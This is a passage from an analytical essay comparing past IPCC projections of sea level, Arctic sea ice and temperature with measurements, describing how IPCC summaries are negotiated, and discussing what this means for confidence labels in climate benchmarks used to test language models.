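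Projections of total sea level rise have matched measurements more closely. Wang and colleagues found that, after removing natural variability, sea level rose at almost exactly the projected rate between 2007 and 2018. The margins in the table are 90% confidence intervals.

| Source | Trend for 2007–2018, mm a year |
|---|---|
| Satellites, NASA version | 3.8 ± 0.3 |
| Satellites, Australian version | 4.0 ± 0.4 |
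| Two reconstructions from tide gauges | 3.7 ± 0.3 and 3.7 ± 0.5 |
| Fifth Assessment, low emissions | 3.9 ± 0.6 |
| Fifth Assessment, medium emissions | 3.8 ± 0.6 |
| Fifth Assessment, high emissions | 3.9 ± 0.5 |

Tide gauges at 177 places on the coast measured an average sea level rise of 3.6 ± 1.7 mm a year. The projections for the same places averaged 3.7 to 4.0 mm a year, depending on the scenario. The measured average was very near the centre of the projections' uncertainty range.

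Ice-sheet losses 45% above the central estimate would have had little visible effect on the agreement between projected and measured sea-level rise. According to the Antarctic Environments Portal, Greenland supplied about 15% of the rise over 1993–2018 and Antarctica about 8%. Thermal expansion (the swelling of seawater as it warms) supplied 46%, mountain glaciers 20%, and changes in water stored on land 11%. In the comparison by Slater and colleagues, the ice-sheet contribution exceeded the central projection by 0.38 mm a year. The combined margin of error on the projected and measured totals is at least √(0.3² + 0.5²), or about 0.6 mm a year. A serious error about the ice sheets could therefore fall within that margin even if every other part of the projection were correct.

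Other parts of the projection were also off-centre. Slangen and colleagues found that the contribution from glaciers was at the low end of the Fifth Assessment's range, while the contribution from changes in water stored on land was at the top of its range. These errors partly cancel in the total, which was closer to its central projection than some of its parts were to theirs. The observed and projected rates still agreed within their uncertainties for every part and for the total.

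A projection can thus be right for partly wrong reasons, so its parts may deserve different levels of confidence. Suppose someone in 1996 had high confidence in the IPCC's projection of total sea level rise and low confidence in its projection for the ice sheets. If the measured rise was 9 cm, both ratings look sensible today. A benchmark of separate sentences could contain both claims, and the accuracy of one wouldn't justify high confidence in the other.

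Errors in the projections for different sources of sea level rise may not keep cancelling each other. Ice sheets and mountain glaciers respond to warming at different rates, and small glaciers contribute less as they run out of ice. If the ice sheets supply a growing share of the rise, an error in their projection will matter more, and the other errors may be too small to offset it.

### Regional projections up to 2022

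Camargo, Malagón-Santos and colleagues extended the check to 2022 and to individual parts of the ocean in *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* (February 2026). Sea level fluctuates much more in individual places than in the global average, so they tested three ways of filtering out the natural swings and kept the one that removed the most. After filtering, the Fifth Assessment's projections agreed with satellite measurements across 96% of the ocean area they studied, within a 90% confidence interval. The projections were too high in some regions and too low in others.

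Projections of mass-driven sea level change, which comes from water and ice moving between land and sea, tended to be too high. Averaged over the ocean, the projected rate was 2.29 mm a year and the measured rate was 1.81 mm. This appears to contradict Slater and colleagues, who found that ice losses were well above the central projection.

The two results cover different things, since mass-driven change includes mountain glaciers and water stored on land as well as the ice sheets. Slangen and colleagues had already found that glaciers contributed less than the central projection, which would lower the measured total. The newer study also includes five more years, in which Antarctic losses paused for a time. It maps where the water went, while Slater and colleagues measured how much ice was lost. When an ice sheet shrinks, its gravity pulls less strongly on the surrounding sea, so water moves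 away and sea level can fall nearby while rising more than average elsewhere. The projections used simplified patterns of ice loss, which could put the rise in the wrong places.

There is also reason to doubt that the projections of mass-driven change were too high, because the measured parts of sea-level change do not add up to the measured total. The other main part, which comes from the density and circulation of seawater, averaged 0.70 mm a year in the measurements and 1.59 mm in the projections. The two measured parts add up to 2.51 mm a year, about 1.2 mm less than the measured total of 3.74 mm. The projected parts add up to 3.88 mm, close to the projected total of 4.0 mm.

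At least one of the measured parts must be too low or incomplete. If 0.5 mm or more of the missing rise came from ice and water on land, the Fifth Assessment's projection of mass-driven change would have been about right or too low. This problem doesn't affect the agreement on total sea level, because satellites measure the total directly. It is therefore safer to trust that agreement than to conclude from this study that the IPCC overestimated ice melt.

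### From the first decade to 2100

The headline projections are for 2100, and early agreement is a weak test of them. Wang and colleagues estimated how fast the rise should accelerate between 2007 and 2032. The answer was 0.035 mm a year, every year, for low emissions and 0.067 for high emissions. If an acceleration *a* stayed constant for *T* years, it would add *aT*²/2 to the rise. The difference between these two scenarios would be

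0.032 × 12²/2 ≈ 2 mm after 12 years, and

0.032 × 93²/2 ≈ 138 mm by 2100.

The real scenarios diverge further, because sea level rise eventually slows under low emissions. A projection could match measurements in 2018 and still be wrong by many centimetres in 2100.

Measured accelerations of sea level rise are still too uncertain to distinguish between the projections. Wang and colleagues obtained values between 0.053 and 0.089 mm/yr² from satellite data since 1993 and tide gauge data since 1970. Most of these values are above the central projection for medium emissions, and some are above the central projection for high emissions, but none is statistically different from any of the scenarios. The measurements also cover earlier years than the projections do, because 2007–2018 is too short a period to measure acceleration reliably.

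Grinsted and Christensen, in *The transient sensitivity of sea level rise*, looked for signs of trouble in a different way. They plotted the average rate of sea-level rise against the average temperature over long periods and found that the points lay close to a straight line:

rate of rise = *S* × (*T* − *T*₀)

Here *T* is the average temperature relative to 1986–2005, *T*₀ is the temperature at which the sea would stop rising, and *S* is the extra rise per century for each degree of warming. They calculated the line from historical records and again from the projections in two IPCC reports. The last column shows the rise each line gives for a century that is on average 2 °C warmer than 1986–2005.

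| Source | *S*, metres per century per °C | *T*₀, °C | Rise in a century 2 °C warmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements, 1850–2017 | 0.40 | −0.70 | 1.08 m |
| Fifth Assessment (2013) | 0.27 | −0.63 | 0.71 m |
| Special report on the ocean and ice (2019) | 0.39 | −0.14 | 0.83 m |

The projections fall well below the historical line. Grinsted and Christensen conclude that the top of the IPCC's "likely" range is probably too low. This fits the higher upper estimates that Garner and colleagues found in individual studies.

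The conclusion depends on extrapolating from only three historical periods to temperatures that none of them reached. Grinsted and Christensen accept that the relationship could change and that the mismatch doesn't necessarily prove a bias in the models. They reply that the line would have to bend downwards to match the projections, whereas the processes scientists worry about in Antarctica would bend it upwards. Their argument is reasonable, but it compares projections with an extrapolation rather than an observed outcome. The historical record might be a poor guide if, for example, mountain glaciers supplied much of the past rise and have less ice left to lose.

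Tests against past sea level also give climate models mixed support. Slangen and colleagues report that models could explain only 51% of the rise between 1901 and 1990, but 91% for 1971–2015 and 99% for 2006–2015. The close recent match does not establish that the models can predict future rise, because researchers already knew those measurements when they ran the comparison, and a model that reproduces a decade of modest ice loss may still fail if the ice sheets start to behave differently.

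The Fifth Assessment gave its sea-level projections medium confidence, and the total rise has so far matched them almost exactly. But the label covers the whole century, including the later decades, when the uncertainty about Antarctica becomes much larger. Twelve years of close agreement therefore can't show that "medium" was too cautious, or that a language model that rated the projections "high" had better judgement.

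### The Sixth Assessment's two sets of projections

Most of the labels in current AI tests come from the Sixth Assessment, whose sea-level projections start in 2020 and are too recent to check. The Sixth Assessment used different methods to project ice loss, so the Fifth Assessment's track record doesn't automatically apply to it. It also raised the projections somewhat, with the bottom of each range moving up more than the top. On a common baseline, the "likely" rise by 2100 went from 0.49–0.95 m to 0.63–1.01 m for high emissions and from 0.25–0.58 m to 0.33–0.62 m for low emissions.

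A brief from the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) extrapolated the 1970–2023 tide-gauge trends to 2050 and found support for the middle of the Sixth Assessment's projected range. The extrapolation assumes that the recent pattern continues, and the main worry about the ice sheets is that they might depart from it.

The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report includes two sets of sea level projections, one with medium confidence and one with low confidence. *From short-term uncertainties to long-term certainties*, a study of the Antarctic ice sheet, gives the medium-confidence range for Antarctica's contribution by 2100 as 0.00 to 0.57 m under very high emissions. The low-confidence set adds processes that scientists understand poorly, such as the collapse of tall ice cliffs at the coast, and its upper end is considerably higher.

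If the low-confidence range contains the narrower medium-confidence range, the true value is at least as likely to fall inside the low-confidence range. A language model would then be right to give that range at least as high a probability.

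## Arctic sea ice, temperature and cases where the IPCC projected too much

For years, summer sea ice in the Arctic was a standard example of climate change happening faster than the IPCC's models projected. Sea ice is frozen seawater that already floats, so it adds almost nothing to sea level when it melts. Scientists track its extent, which is the total area of ocean with at least 15% ice cover. Extent reaches its yearly low in September.

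### The September decline up to 2006

In *Arctic sea ice decline*, Stroeve, Holland and colleagues (2007) compared measured ice extent with simulations from the Fourth Assessment's climate models. For September, they kept the 13 models whose average ice extent was within 20% of the measured average. The ice shrank faster than the models simulated on average in every period they tried.

| Period | Measured change per decade | Models' average | Individual simulations |
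|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–2006 | −7.8% | −2.5% | None matched; the largest was −5.4% |
| 1979–2006 | −9.1% | −4.3% | 5 of 29 were comparable |
| 1995–2006 | −17.9% | −6.6% | 6 came within 20% |

Measured sea ice declined about three times as fast as the models simulated on average over the longest period, and about twice as fast over the satellite era, which began in 1979. The earlier data came partly from ships and aircraft and are less reliable. Stroeve and colleagues calculated that summer ice loss was about 30 years ahead of the average simulation.

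They gave two possible explanations. The observed decline could have been a rare event in which natural variability added to the effect of greenhouse gases. Between 1989 and 1995, unusual winds pushed much of the Arctic's thick ice into the Atlantic, and the thinner ice left behind melted more easily. Or the models could have responded too weakly to greenhouse gases. Most of them simulated sea ice crudely, and the two that best matched the satellite record had relatively sophisticated ice components.

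The comparison could not separate these explanations. If the models' average is the true response to greenhouse gases, greenhouse gases account for 2.55/7.77, or 33%, of the decline since 1953, and natural variability for the rest. But this calculation assumes the models are right, which is the point in dispute. The simulations also mostly covered past years, so the study tested the models behind the Fourth Assessment more than any forecast in it.

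### The pause after 2005

September sea ice hit record lows in 2007 and again in 2012, and some researchers predicted an ice-free Arctic summer before 2020. Instead, the decline almost stopped. *Minimal Arctic Sea Ice Loss in the Last 20 Years*, by England, Polvani and colleagues, reports that September extent fell by only 0.29 to 0.35 million km² per decade between 2005 and 2024, depending on the dataset. That rate is not statistically different from zero, and it is four to five times slower than the loss between 1993 and 2012.

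England and colleagues then searched two newer generations of climate models for similar pauses. On average across the models, the chance of a decline as slow as the real one in those 20 years was nearly 20%, with a range from 0% to about 40%. The two models that never produced such a pause both respond very strongly to greenhouse gases, and their simulated ice shrank too steadily for natural variability to hide the loss.

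The pause in summer sea ice loss has continued. NSIDC's *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026) reports a 2026 minimum of 4.60 million km², and *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum* (Thoman, 2026) finds no significant trend in the yearly minimum since 2007. Starting in 2007 helps flatten the trend, because that year was a record low. The 20 lowest minimums in the satellite record all occurred in the last 20 years.

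Despite the pause, the typical minimum is now 34% lower than in the early 1980s, according to Thoman, a decline of roughly 8% per decade. The Fourth Assessment's models averaged a decline of 4.3% per decade for 1979–2006. The comparison is rough because the models' simulated loss sped up over time, but it suggests that the pause has not closed the gap that Stroeve and colleagues found.

A similar pause had appeared in the winter ice data by the early 2020s, but *Record-low 2025 and 2026 ice extents restore Arctic winter sea-ice decline* (Chan, Silvano and Josey, 2026) shows that it ended with those two winters. Average extent for February and March fell by 0.93 million km² between 2024 and 2025, the largest one-year drop on record for those months. It recovered by about a third of that in 2026 but was still the second lowest on record. With both winters included, the 20-year downward trend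 is significant again. The 30-year trend had shown a decline throughout.

Anyone judging the models on Arctic sea ice would have concluded in 2007 that they projected ice loss far too slowly, and might have concluded in 2024 that they projected it too quickly. The verdict could change even if the models did not, because the two evaluations would cover different years.

### What a single history can show

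The measured trend over any period has two parts:

measured trend = response to human influence + natural variability

Modellers can separate human influence from natural variability by running the same model many times with the same emissions. England (2025), in *Why the recent slowdown in Arctic sea ice loss is only temporary*, explains that small chaotic differences make the runs diverge, so their average shows the effect of human influence and their spread shows natural variability. The real climate's single history should resemble one of the runs, but it need not match their average.

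This limits what one outcome can reveal about a range. Suppose a report gives a 90% range for a trend, and you think it equally likely that such ranges contain the outcome 90% of the time, as they should, or only 50% of the time. If the measured trend falls inside the range, the probability that the ranges are sound rises from 50% to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 64%.

If it falls outside, the probability drops to

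0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 17%.

A miss is more informative than a hit, but only if you chose the period before seeing the data. A well-calibrated 90% range would miss at least one of five independent periods 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). In practice, researchers look hardest at sea ice after it changes unexpectedly. Stroeve and colleagues wrote after several years of extreme loss, and England and colleagues chose 2005–2024 because the decline had stalled. A model is more likely to produce a pause in at least one 20-year period than in those particular years, so the pause is even less surprising than "nearly 20%" suggests.

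More periods would help, but 48 years of satellite data contain only two 20-year periods that don't overlap. The three periods Stroeve and colleagues used all overlap, so their results are closer to one piece of evidence than three.

### Past projections of temperature

Temperature is a better test because the record is longer and less noisy. The complaint that researchers check only the projections that failed also largely doesn't apply. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues searched the literature from 1970 onwards for every model projection that gave both future temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels used to project them. They added the main projections from the IPCC's first three reports, for a total of 17, and compared each with measurements from its publication until 2017 or the end of the projection.

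Ten of the 17 agreed with the measured warming within the margin of error. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

To separate errors in the physics from bad guesses about emissions, Hausfather and colleagues divided each projection's warming, Δ*T*, by its change in forcing, Δ*F*. Forcing is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences trap, in watts per square metre. They then multiplied by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

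implied response = 3.7 × Δ*T* / Δ*F*

Hausfather and colleagues calculated the same quantity from measurements. On this test, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with the measurements, and the researchers found no evidence that the models systematically overestimated or underestimated warming.

The improvement from 10 to 14 looks better than it is. The study also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming no change. The average was 0.69 both before and after the correction. Nobody knows the real forcing exactly, so the correction widens the margins of error for many projections, and wider margins make agreement easier. The scores for the IPCC's own reports moved in both directions:

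| IPCC report | Period tested | Skill before correction | Skill after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1990) | 1990–2017 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Second (1995) | 1995–2017 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Third (2001) | 2001–2017 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Fourth (2007) | 2007–2017 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Hausfather and colleagues kept the Fourth Assessment out of their main count because ten years were too few to judge it.

The correction made the biggest difference to the 1990 report. Its "business as usual" projection had a best estimate of about 0.3 °C of warming per decade, and its projected forcing rose 55% faster than actual forcing. If warming is proportional to forcing, the same model with the right forcing would have projected 0.3/1.55, or about 0.19 °C per decade. Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts arguments against mainstream climate science, reports measured warming of about 0.39 °C from 1990 to 2011,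 which is also about 0.19 °C per decade. The 1990 report projected too much warming mainly because its projected forcing was too high.

A 1988 projection by James Hansen and colleagues does worse on the same calculation. The scenario they described as perhaps the most plausible of their three overestimated later warming by about 54%, while its forcing rose only 27% too fast. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an excess of about 21%. That is within the margin of error, but critics who said the model projected somewhat too much warming may have been right.

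### Whether warming is now faster than expected

Since 2023, the dispute has been about whether the planet is warming faster than it used to. Foster and Rahmstorf, in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, tested five temperature datasets and found no statistically significant acceleration since the 1970s in the raw data. After they estimated and removed the effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun, the acceleration was significant at more than 98% confidence in all five.

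The size of the acceleration depends on the curve Foster and Rahmstorf fitted. A smooth curve gives a latest rate of 0.25 to 0.29 °C per decade, while two straight lines that meet in 2013 or 2014 give 0.34 to 0.42 °C. They think the straight lines describe recent years better. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, considers their methods generally sound but points out that the procedure for removing El Niño's effect on temperature is imperfect, and that their significance tests ignore the resulting error.

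Other estimates cover a similar range. *Scientists warn that global warming is accelerating* (ten Brinke, 2025) reports an annual update by dozens of climate scientists that put human-caused warming at 0.27 °C per decade for 2015–2024. *Big if True* (Sinclair, 2026) quotes a paper that found a rate of 0.40 °C per decade for 2011–2025, twice the rate for 1971–2025. Sinclair notes that the 2011–2025 period follows a stretch of slow warming and includes the strong El Niño of 2015–16, and that the climate scientist Andrew Dessler would want about 30 years of data before drawing a firm conclusion.

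A real acceleration would not by itself mean that the IPCC had projected too little warming. Lenssen examined the latest-generation models whose climate sensitivity was in the likely range. Their average warming rate rose from 0.18 °C per decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30 °C in 2013–2025, and the measured temperatures fell within their range. Foster and Rahmstorf likewise write that the Sixth Assessment's standard scenarios include some acceleration and that the measurements are within the models' range. If the rate of 0.40 °C per decade lasted for decades, the IPCC would clearly have projected too little warming. Fifteen years is too short a period to tell, just as the sea-ice pause was too short to show that the models overstated the ice loss.

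### The Himalayan glacier date

The IPCC's best-known overstatement appeared in the Fourth Assessment's volume on impacts. The chapter on Asia called the likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 "very high" if warming continued at its current rate. Many of these glaciers are hundreds of metres thick and could not melt so quickly. The chapter's next sentence contradicted the claim by stating that 100,000 km² would remain in 2035.

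The IPCC cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF, which relied on a 1999 magazine article about an Indian glaciologist's prediction. The area figures match those in a 1996 study of all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions. That study gave the year as 2350 rather than 2035, so someone may have swapped the digits.

During review, the Japanese government asked how certain the statement was, and an expert reviewer cited evidence that some glaciers in the region were growing, but the authors kept the date. After glaciologists publicised the mistake, the IPCC admitted in January 2010 that the chapter had not met its standards of evidence. The InterAcademy Council's review later that year found that the authors had not considered the reviewers' comments carefully enough, and that the editors responsible for checking this had not made them do so.

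The date did not appear in the Summary for Policymakers, where far more people would have examined it. But AI benchmarks such as *ClimateX* draw on the full volumes, which contain thousands of sentences that got less attention. If a benchmark had used this sentence with "very high" as its reference label, a language model that answered "low" would have received the worst possible score, even though "low" was the better answer.

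### The case that the IPCC exaggerates

Critics can build a reasonable argument from these cases. The 1990 report projected too much warming. The Himalayan date was far too early, and it survived review even though people questioned it. Most of the older projections that Hausfather and colleagues examined also assumed too much carbon dioxide, in some cases 40 parts per million above the real level. Many studies of climate impacts have relied on RCP8.5, the highest emission scenario in the Fifth Assessment, although the Sixth Assessment describes such high emissions as having a low likelihood. A reader who took those impacts as a forecast would expect too much damage, even if the physics was right.

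Roger Pielke Jr. called it "laughable" to say that the projections of 1988, 1990, 1995, 2001 and 2007 were all right, because they disagreed with one another. He made this argument in an older comment that he reposted below *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (Gavin, 2019), the RealClimate article that announced the study by Hausfather and colleagues.

Another commenter replied with the analogy of a doctor who estimates a patient's cancer risk at zero, one and two packs of cigarettes a day. If the patient then smokes a pack and a half, none of the three estimates applies exactly, but the doctor's model of smoking and cancer may still be correct. Similarly, projections that assume different emissions can give different figures for future warming even if they use the same estimate of how strongly the climate responds to emissions.

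That is a good defence of the models but a weaker one of the reports, because someone who planned around "business as usual" in 1990 still prepared for too much warming, whatever the cause of the error. Emissions estimates have also erred in the other direction. Early estimates of the growth in China's emissions, for example, were much too low. Modellers also include very high and very low scenarios to cover the range of possible futures. The forecasts of an ice-free Arctic before 2020 came from individual researchers, so they count against those researchers and not against the IPCC.

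Scenarios also complicate tests of AI systems. "Under very high emissions, heat deaths will triple" can be a sound finding even if emissions never get that high. A language model's low rating of this statement might reflect low confidence in the science or in the scenario. A benchmark that counts only label agreement scores both cases the same way.

### Where under-prediction occurs

The IPCC's temperature projections have not been systematically too high or too low. If scientists' reluctance to cause alarm lowered the IPCC's projections in general, it should have lowered these, because temperature gets the most publicity and has drawn the most attacks. The IPCC most clearly under-predicted the decline in summer sea ice before 2007 and, in its 1996 projections, the loss from the ice sheets. Modellers represented both kinds of ice crudely at the time, so missing physics explains these errors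 better than reticence does.

Reticence could still matter where the evidence is thin. The physics of warming is well understood and the measurements are good, so authors have little room to understate warming. They have more room when they judge how fast an ice sheet might collapse or how a species will cope with heat. But the Himalayan date came from one of those less certain areas, and it was far too alarming.

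Under-prediction therefore seems limited to particular processes and periods, and treating it as a rule would have led to mistakes. A language model might have learned from the papers of 2007 to 2012 that Arctic ice always disappears faster than the IPCC expects. It might then have given an ice-free summer before 2020 a high probability, well above anything in the reports. That divergence from the IPCC would have been real overconfidence, and the reports would have been more accurate.

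## How authors and governments agree on the wording and the confidence

The Himalayan date appeared in a chapter, which governments did not review line by line, and not in the summary, which they did. Scientists write the chapters and choose the confidence levels in them, while governments and scientists negotiate the summary. When critics say that politics weakens the IPCC's findings, they usually mean the summary. Most labels in a benchmark such as *ClimateX* probably come from the chapters, so disagreements among chapter authors matter more for tests of AI systems than the better-known disputes between governments.

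### From a chapter to the summary

The carbon budget is a useful finding to follow because it was new. It is the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit while keeping warming below a chosen limit. *Changing climate change* (Lahn, 2020) shows that the concept was central to the Fifth Assessment but absent from the Fourth, which instead discussed the level at which greenhouse gases in the atmosphere should stabilise.

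Governments approve an outline of each report before the writing begins. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, based on her observation of IPCC sessions between 2014 and 2022, describes delegates testing the terms in these outlines. Some have opposed references to "fossil fuel". The author teams then work on their own. Governments can comment in the second round of review, but they have no vote on a chapter's sentences or its confidence levels.

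A smaller team drafts the Summary for Policymakers. According to *The Politics of Approval*, a study of these negotiations, the team usually includes two authors from each chapter and condenses a volume of more than 1,000 pages to about 30. Most findings are left out at this stage because there is no room for them. Of the people who drafted the summaries of the Fifth and Sixth Assessments, 34% came from the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. Governments send written comments on the draft, and the team has about two weeks to revise it before the approval session.

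The IPCC's approval procedure doesn't remove everything that someone might dislike. The carbon budget stayed in the summary even though it supported calls to phase out emissions altogether, which was awkward for many governments. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) reports that the findings on cumulative emissions grew from 145 words in the draft that governments received to 275 in the final summary. Lahn argues that the IPCC's procedure gave scientists the means to change how governments saw the climate problem.

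### The approval session

According to an IPCC factsheet, governments "approve" a summary by discussing every line with the authors until the participating countries agree. They "accept" the chapters as a comprehensive, objective and balanced account without discussing them line by line.

De Pryck describes what can happen to a sentence in a summary. If no delegation objects, it passes. If some do, the authors on the podium explain the science and suggest another wording. If that fails, a few unhappy delegations may join the authors in an informal "huddle" at the back of the room. A larger number go to a "contact group", a formal side meeting chaired by two government delegates, which can last for days. The sentence then returns to the full session. If delegations still disagree, a footnote or the minutes can record the dissent, or the governments can agree to delete the sentence.

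Authors have considerable power in this process. Any change must be consistent with the chapters, and De Pryck explains that changing a statement without the authors' consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. In 2014, delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the Synthesis Report, which combines the findings of the three working groups. The philosopher John Broome, one of the authors, recalled that the authors threatened to resign and that the two sides reached agreement the next day.

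But authors also look for governments' "red lines" before the session, and De Pryck writes that this can lead them to censor themselves. Comparing drafts with final texts won't reveal what authors left out of the drafts for this reason.

Wording negotiated for the summary can also lead to changes in the chapters. Once governments have accepted a chapter, authors may make only minor edits and changes needed to match the summary, and they have to identify those changes in writing. If a confidence level changed in the session, it could therefore change in a chapter too, though readers could find the change in the written list.

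### How many labels governments negotiated

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many of the 8,094 *ClimateX* sentences come from summaries. It would be easy to make, because the dataset records each sentence's page. Without it, the length of the reports allows a rough estimate. Suppose a summary takes up 30 pages of a 1,000-page volume, and labelled sentences are *d* times as common on those pages as on the others. The summary's share of the labels is then

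30*d* / (30*d* + 970).

That share is 3% if labels are equally common everywhere and 13% if they are five times as common in the summary, which would be between 9 and 40 of the 300 test sentences. The true share could be lower because the volumes run to more than 1,000 pages. The Technical Summary, a separate digest in the same volume, is counted with the chapters here because governments accept it without discussing it line by line.

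One way to test for political influence is to take findings that appear in both the summary and the chapters, and check whether the label in the summary is lower than the one the chapter authors first chose. Checking whether models look more overconfident on sentences from the summaries would be misleading, because the drafting team picks which findings to include, and these may differ from the rest in many ways.

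### What changes between the draft and the final summary

Mach and colleagues studied all eight summaries of the Fourth and Fifth Assessments. Every summary grew between the draft that governments received and the final version, by 17% to 53%. For the Fifth Assessment's summary on impacts, they also listed all 886 changes and labeled each change with one or two purposes. The summary's authors made 598 of the changes before the approval session, in response to written comments. The other 288 came from the session.

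| Purpose of the change | Share before the session | Share during the session |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigour | 18% | 10% |
| Explanation | 12% | 14% |
| Emphasis | 9% | 12% |
| Comprehensiveness | 8% | 15% |
| Policy relevance | 6% | 15% |
| Degree of qualification | 5% | 6% |
| Balance | 3% | 5% |

The category closest to a changed confidence level, "degree of qualification", applies to 89 of the 886 changes, 34 of them made in the session. The article doesn't report how many of these raised or lowered a confidence level, but a reader could count them from its data file, which lists every change. Even if all 34 had lowered one, they would make up less than an eighth of the session's changes. Governments spent far more effort adding examples and making the text relevant to policy.

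This is only one summary out of eight, and there was fairly little disagreement over it. Three of the four researchers had also edited the report it belongs to, so they understood unusually well why each change happened, but they also had a reason to view the process favorably.

The summaries lost material where governments could not agree. In 2014, the summary on mitigation lost three figures and ten further panels that grouped countries' emissions by region or income, and its section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. The Synthesis Report lost a box about the UN climate convention's aim of preventing dangerous climate change. A box on the same subject in the summary on impacts had grown by a third a few months earlier, so the topic alone didn't decide the outcome. Mach and colleagues think the mood of a session and the skill of its chairs matter too.

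EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text of the Latest IPCC 'Summary for Policymakers'* describes another omission, from the March 2023 session where governments approved the summary of the Sixth Assessment's Synthesis Report. It relays the journalist Ajit Niranjan's account that Finland tried to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia pushed back, and the line did not appear. EcoWatch reasonably calls this a weakening of the message, but it doesn't affect a test of calibration, because a sentence that governments leave out has no label to compare with a model's answer.

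Governments have also asked for more emphasis on uncertainty. *The Politics of Approval* recounts that at the first such negotiation, in 1990, the American delegation wanted the summary to stress uncertainty and the Soviet delegation wanted extra caveats. De Pryck notes that observers recorded many attempts in the IPCC's early years by Saudi Arabia and the United States to keep attention on what scientists did not know.

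A confidence label can become too low if a government gets the claim weakened and the label stays the same. Suppose a draft contains "heat deaths will triple by 2100 (medium confidence)", and governments and authors agree on "heat deaths will increase by 2100 (medium confidence)" instead. Deaths can't triple without increasing, so the new claim is at least as likely to be true as the old one, and probably much more likely. Unless the authors raise the label, a model that answers "high" may now have the better answer. This example is invented, but critics of the approval sessions do complain that they make the wording vaguer.

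The negotiations over the Seventh Assessment have concerned its outlines and timetable, since there are no findings to approve yet. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *62nd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-62)* (2025) describes a March 2025 meeting in Hangzhou, China, that ended more than 30 hours late. Many of the smallest delegations had left by then and missed the final decisions. The United States did not attend, for the first time in the IPCC's history.

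Delegates even argued over the minutes of the previous meeting. Saudi Arabia disliked words such as "many" and "some", and wanted "general support" for closer work with the UN's biodiversity panel changed to "support was expressed". France, Germany, Chile and several others wanted to keep such qualifiers, and the panel postponed the matter. Delegates will therefore probably argue at least as hard over the next summaries, and the smallest countries may again leave before the end.

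### The missing projection for West Antarctica

The best-documented case of authors failing to agree on a finding concerns the West Antarctic ice sheet, which holds enough ice to raise sea level by about 5 m. The disagreement was mainly among scientists. The Third Assessment, published in 2001, projected that the ice sheet would stay stable until 2100 and gave a highly uncertain upper limit for how fast it could disintegrate after that.

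While the next team was writing the Fourth Assessment, new observations showed ice flowing into the sea faster than the models could explain. In early 2002, a large part of the Larsen B ice shelf broke up within weeks, and the glaciers behind it sped up. The team decided it could not project West Antarctica's contribution to sea-level rise at all, for this century or later ones. Its 2007 summary projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm. The team stated in a note that this range excluded future rapid changes in ice flow, and wrote in the text that there was "no consensus on their magnitude".

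Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues criticised this in *The Limits of Consensus* (*Science*, 2007). The top of the range was lower than in 2001, partly because of a change in what the range covered, so the uncertainty seemed to have shrunk just as scientists were discovering how little they understood. Oppenheimer and colleagues thought the report's authors should have looked beyond the models, for example by asking experts for their own estimates. Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* contains long extracts from the paper.

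They compared the case with ozone depletion. From 1974, scientists projected ozone loss with models of reactions between gases. Nearly all the models left out other kinds of reaction, which most researchers had discounted. Those reactions turned out to explain the Antarctic ozone hole, which scientists reported in 1985. Some scientists had worried about them earlier, but the assessments of the time had mostly played down the problem.

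Five Working Group I authors replied in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (Solomon, Alley and colleagues, 2008). They called several of the critics' statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led them to understate the risk. According to Skeptical Science, they argued that the report had openly said its authors could not agree on how large the effect of rapid ice loss might be. The report's summary also warned that larger rises in sea level could not be ruled out.

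Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues answered in their *Response* (2008) that a number in a prominent table is more visible than a qualification in the text. Three of the four had worked on the Fourth Assessment. Solomon and colleagues can defend themselves well against the charge of hiding the problem, since anyone who read the whole summary would have found the warning. That defence works less well for the number, because people often quote it alone. Benchmarks quote sentences alone by design, and a model that saw "18 to 59 cm" without the note, and rated it low because rapid ice loss could add more, would have understood the science well.

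O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, used interviews and IPCC documents to find out why the projection disappeared. The main reason was new data, but the IPCC had also changed the writing teams and the structure of the report, which made it harder for the teams to handle a subject that was changing at the same time.

None of the people interviewed for the study about this case mentioned pressure to reach a consensus, according to a passage that the climate scientist Judith Curry reproduces in *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (Curry, 2012). An essay published by Common Dreams (2019) blames underestimates partly on "univocality", a felt need to speak with a single voice, but in this case the IPCC authors reported that they had no common view. The finding is more believable because it doesn't help the researchers' broader case. Oreskes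 had argued that scientists avoid drama, and Oppenheimer had written the 2007 critique. Curry, who has often criticised the IPCC, saw no misconduct either, though she thought the 2001 report had been overconfident.

Other teams on the same assessment handled disagreement differently. The climate sensitivity team gave a wide range of possible values. Working Group II gave a range, with a stated confidence, for the ice sheets' long-term contribution to sea level, while Working Group I gave no range. Whether a benchmark has a label for a finding can therefore depend on which team wrote about it. Oppenheimer later said that no "traceable and consistent procedure" had led to the decision on Antarctica, according to Climate Etc.'s *Expert judgement and uncertainty quantification for climate change* (2016).

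### What experts say on their own

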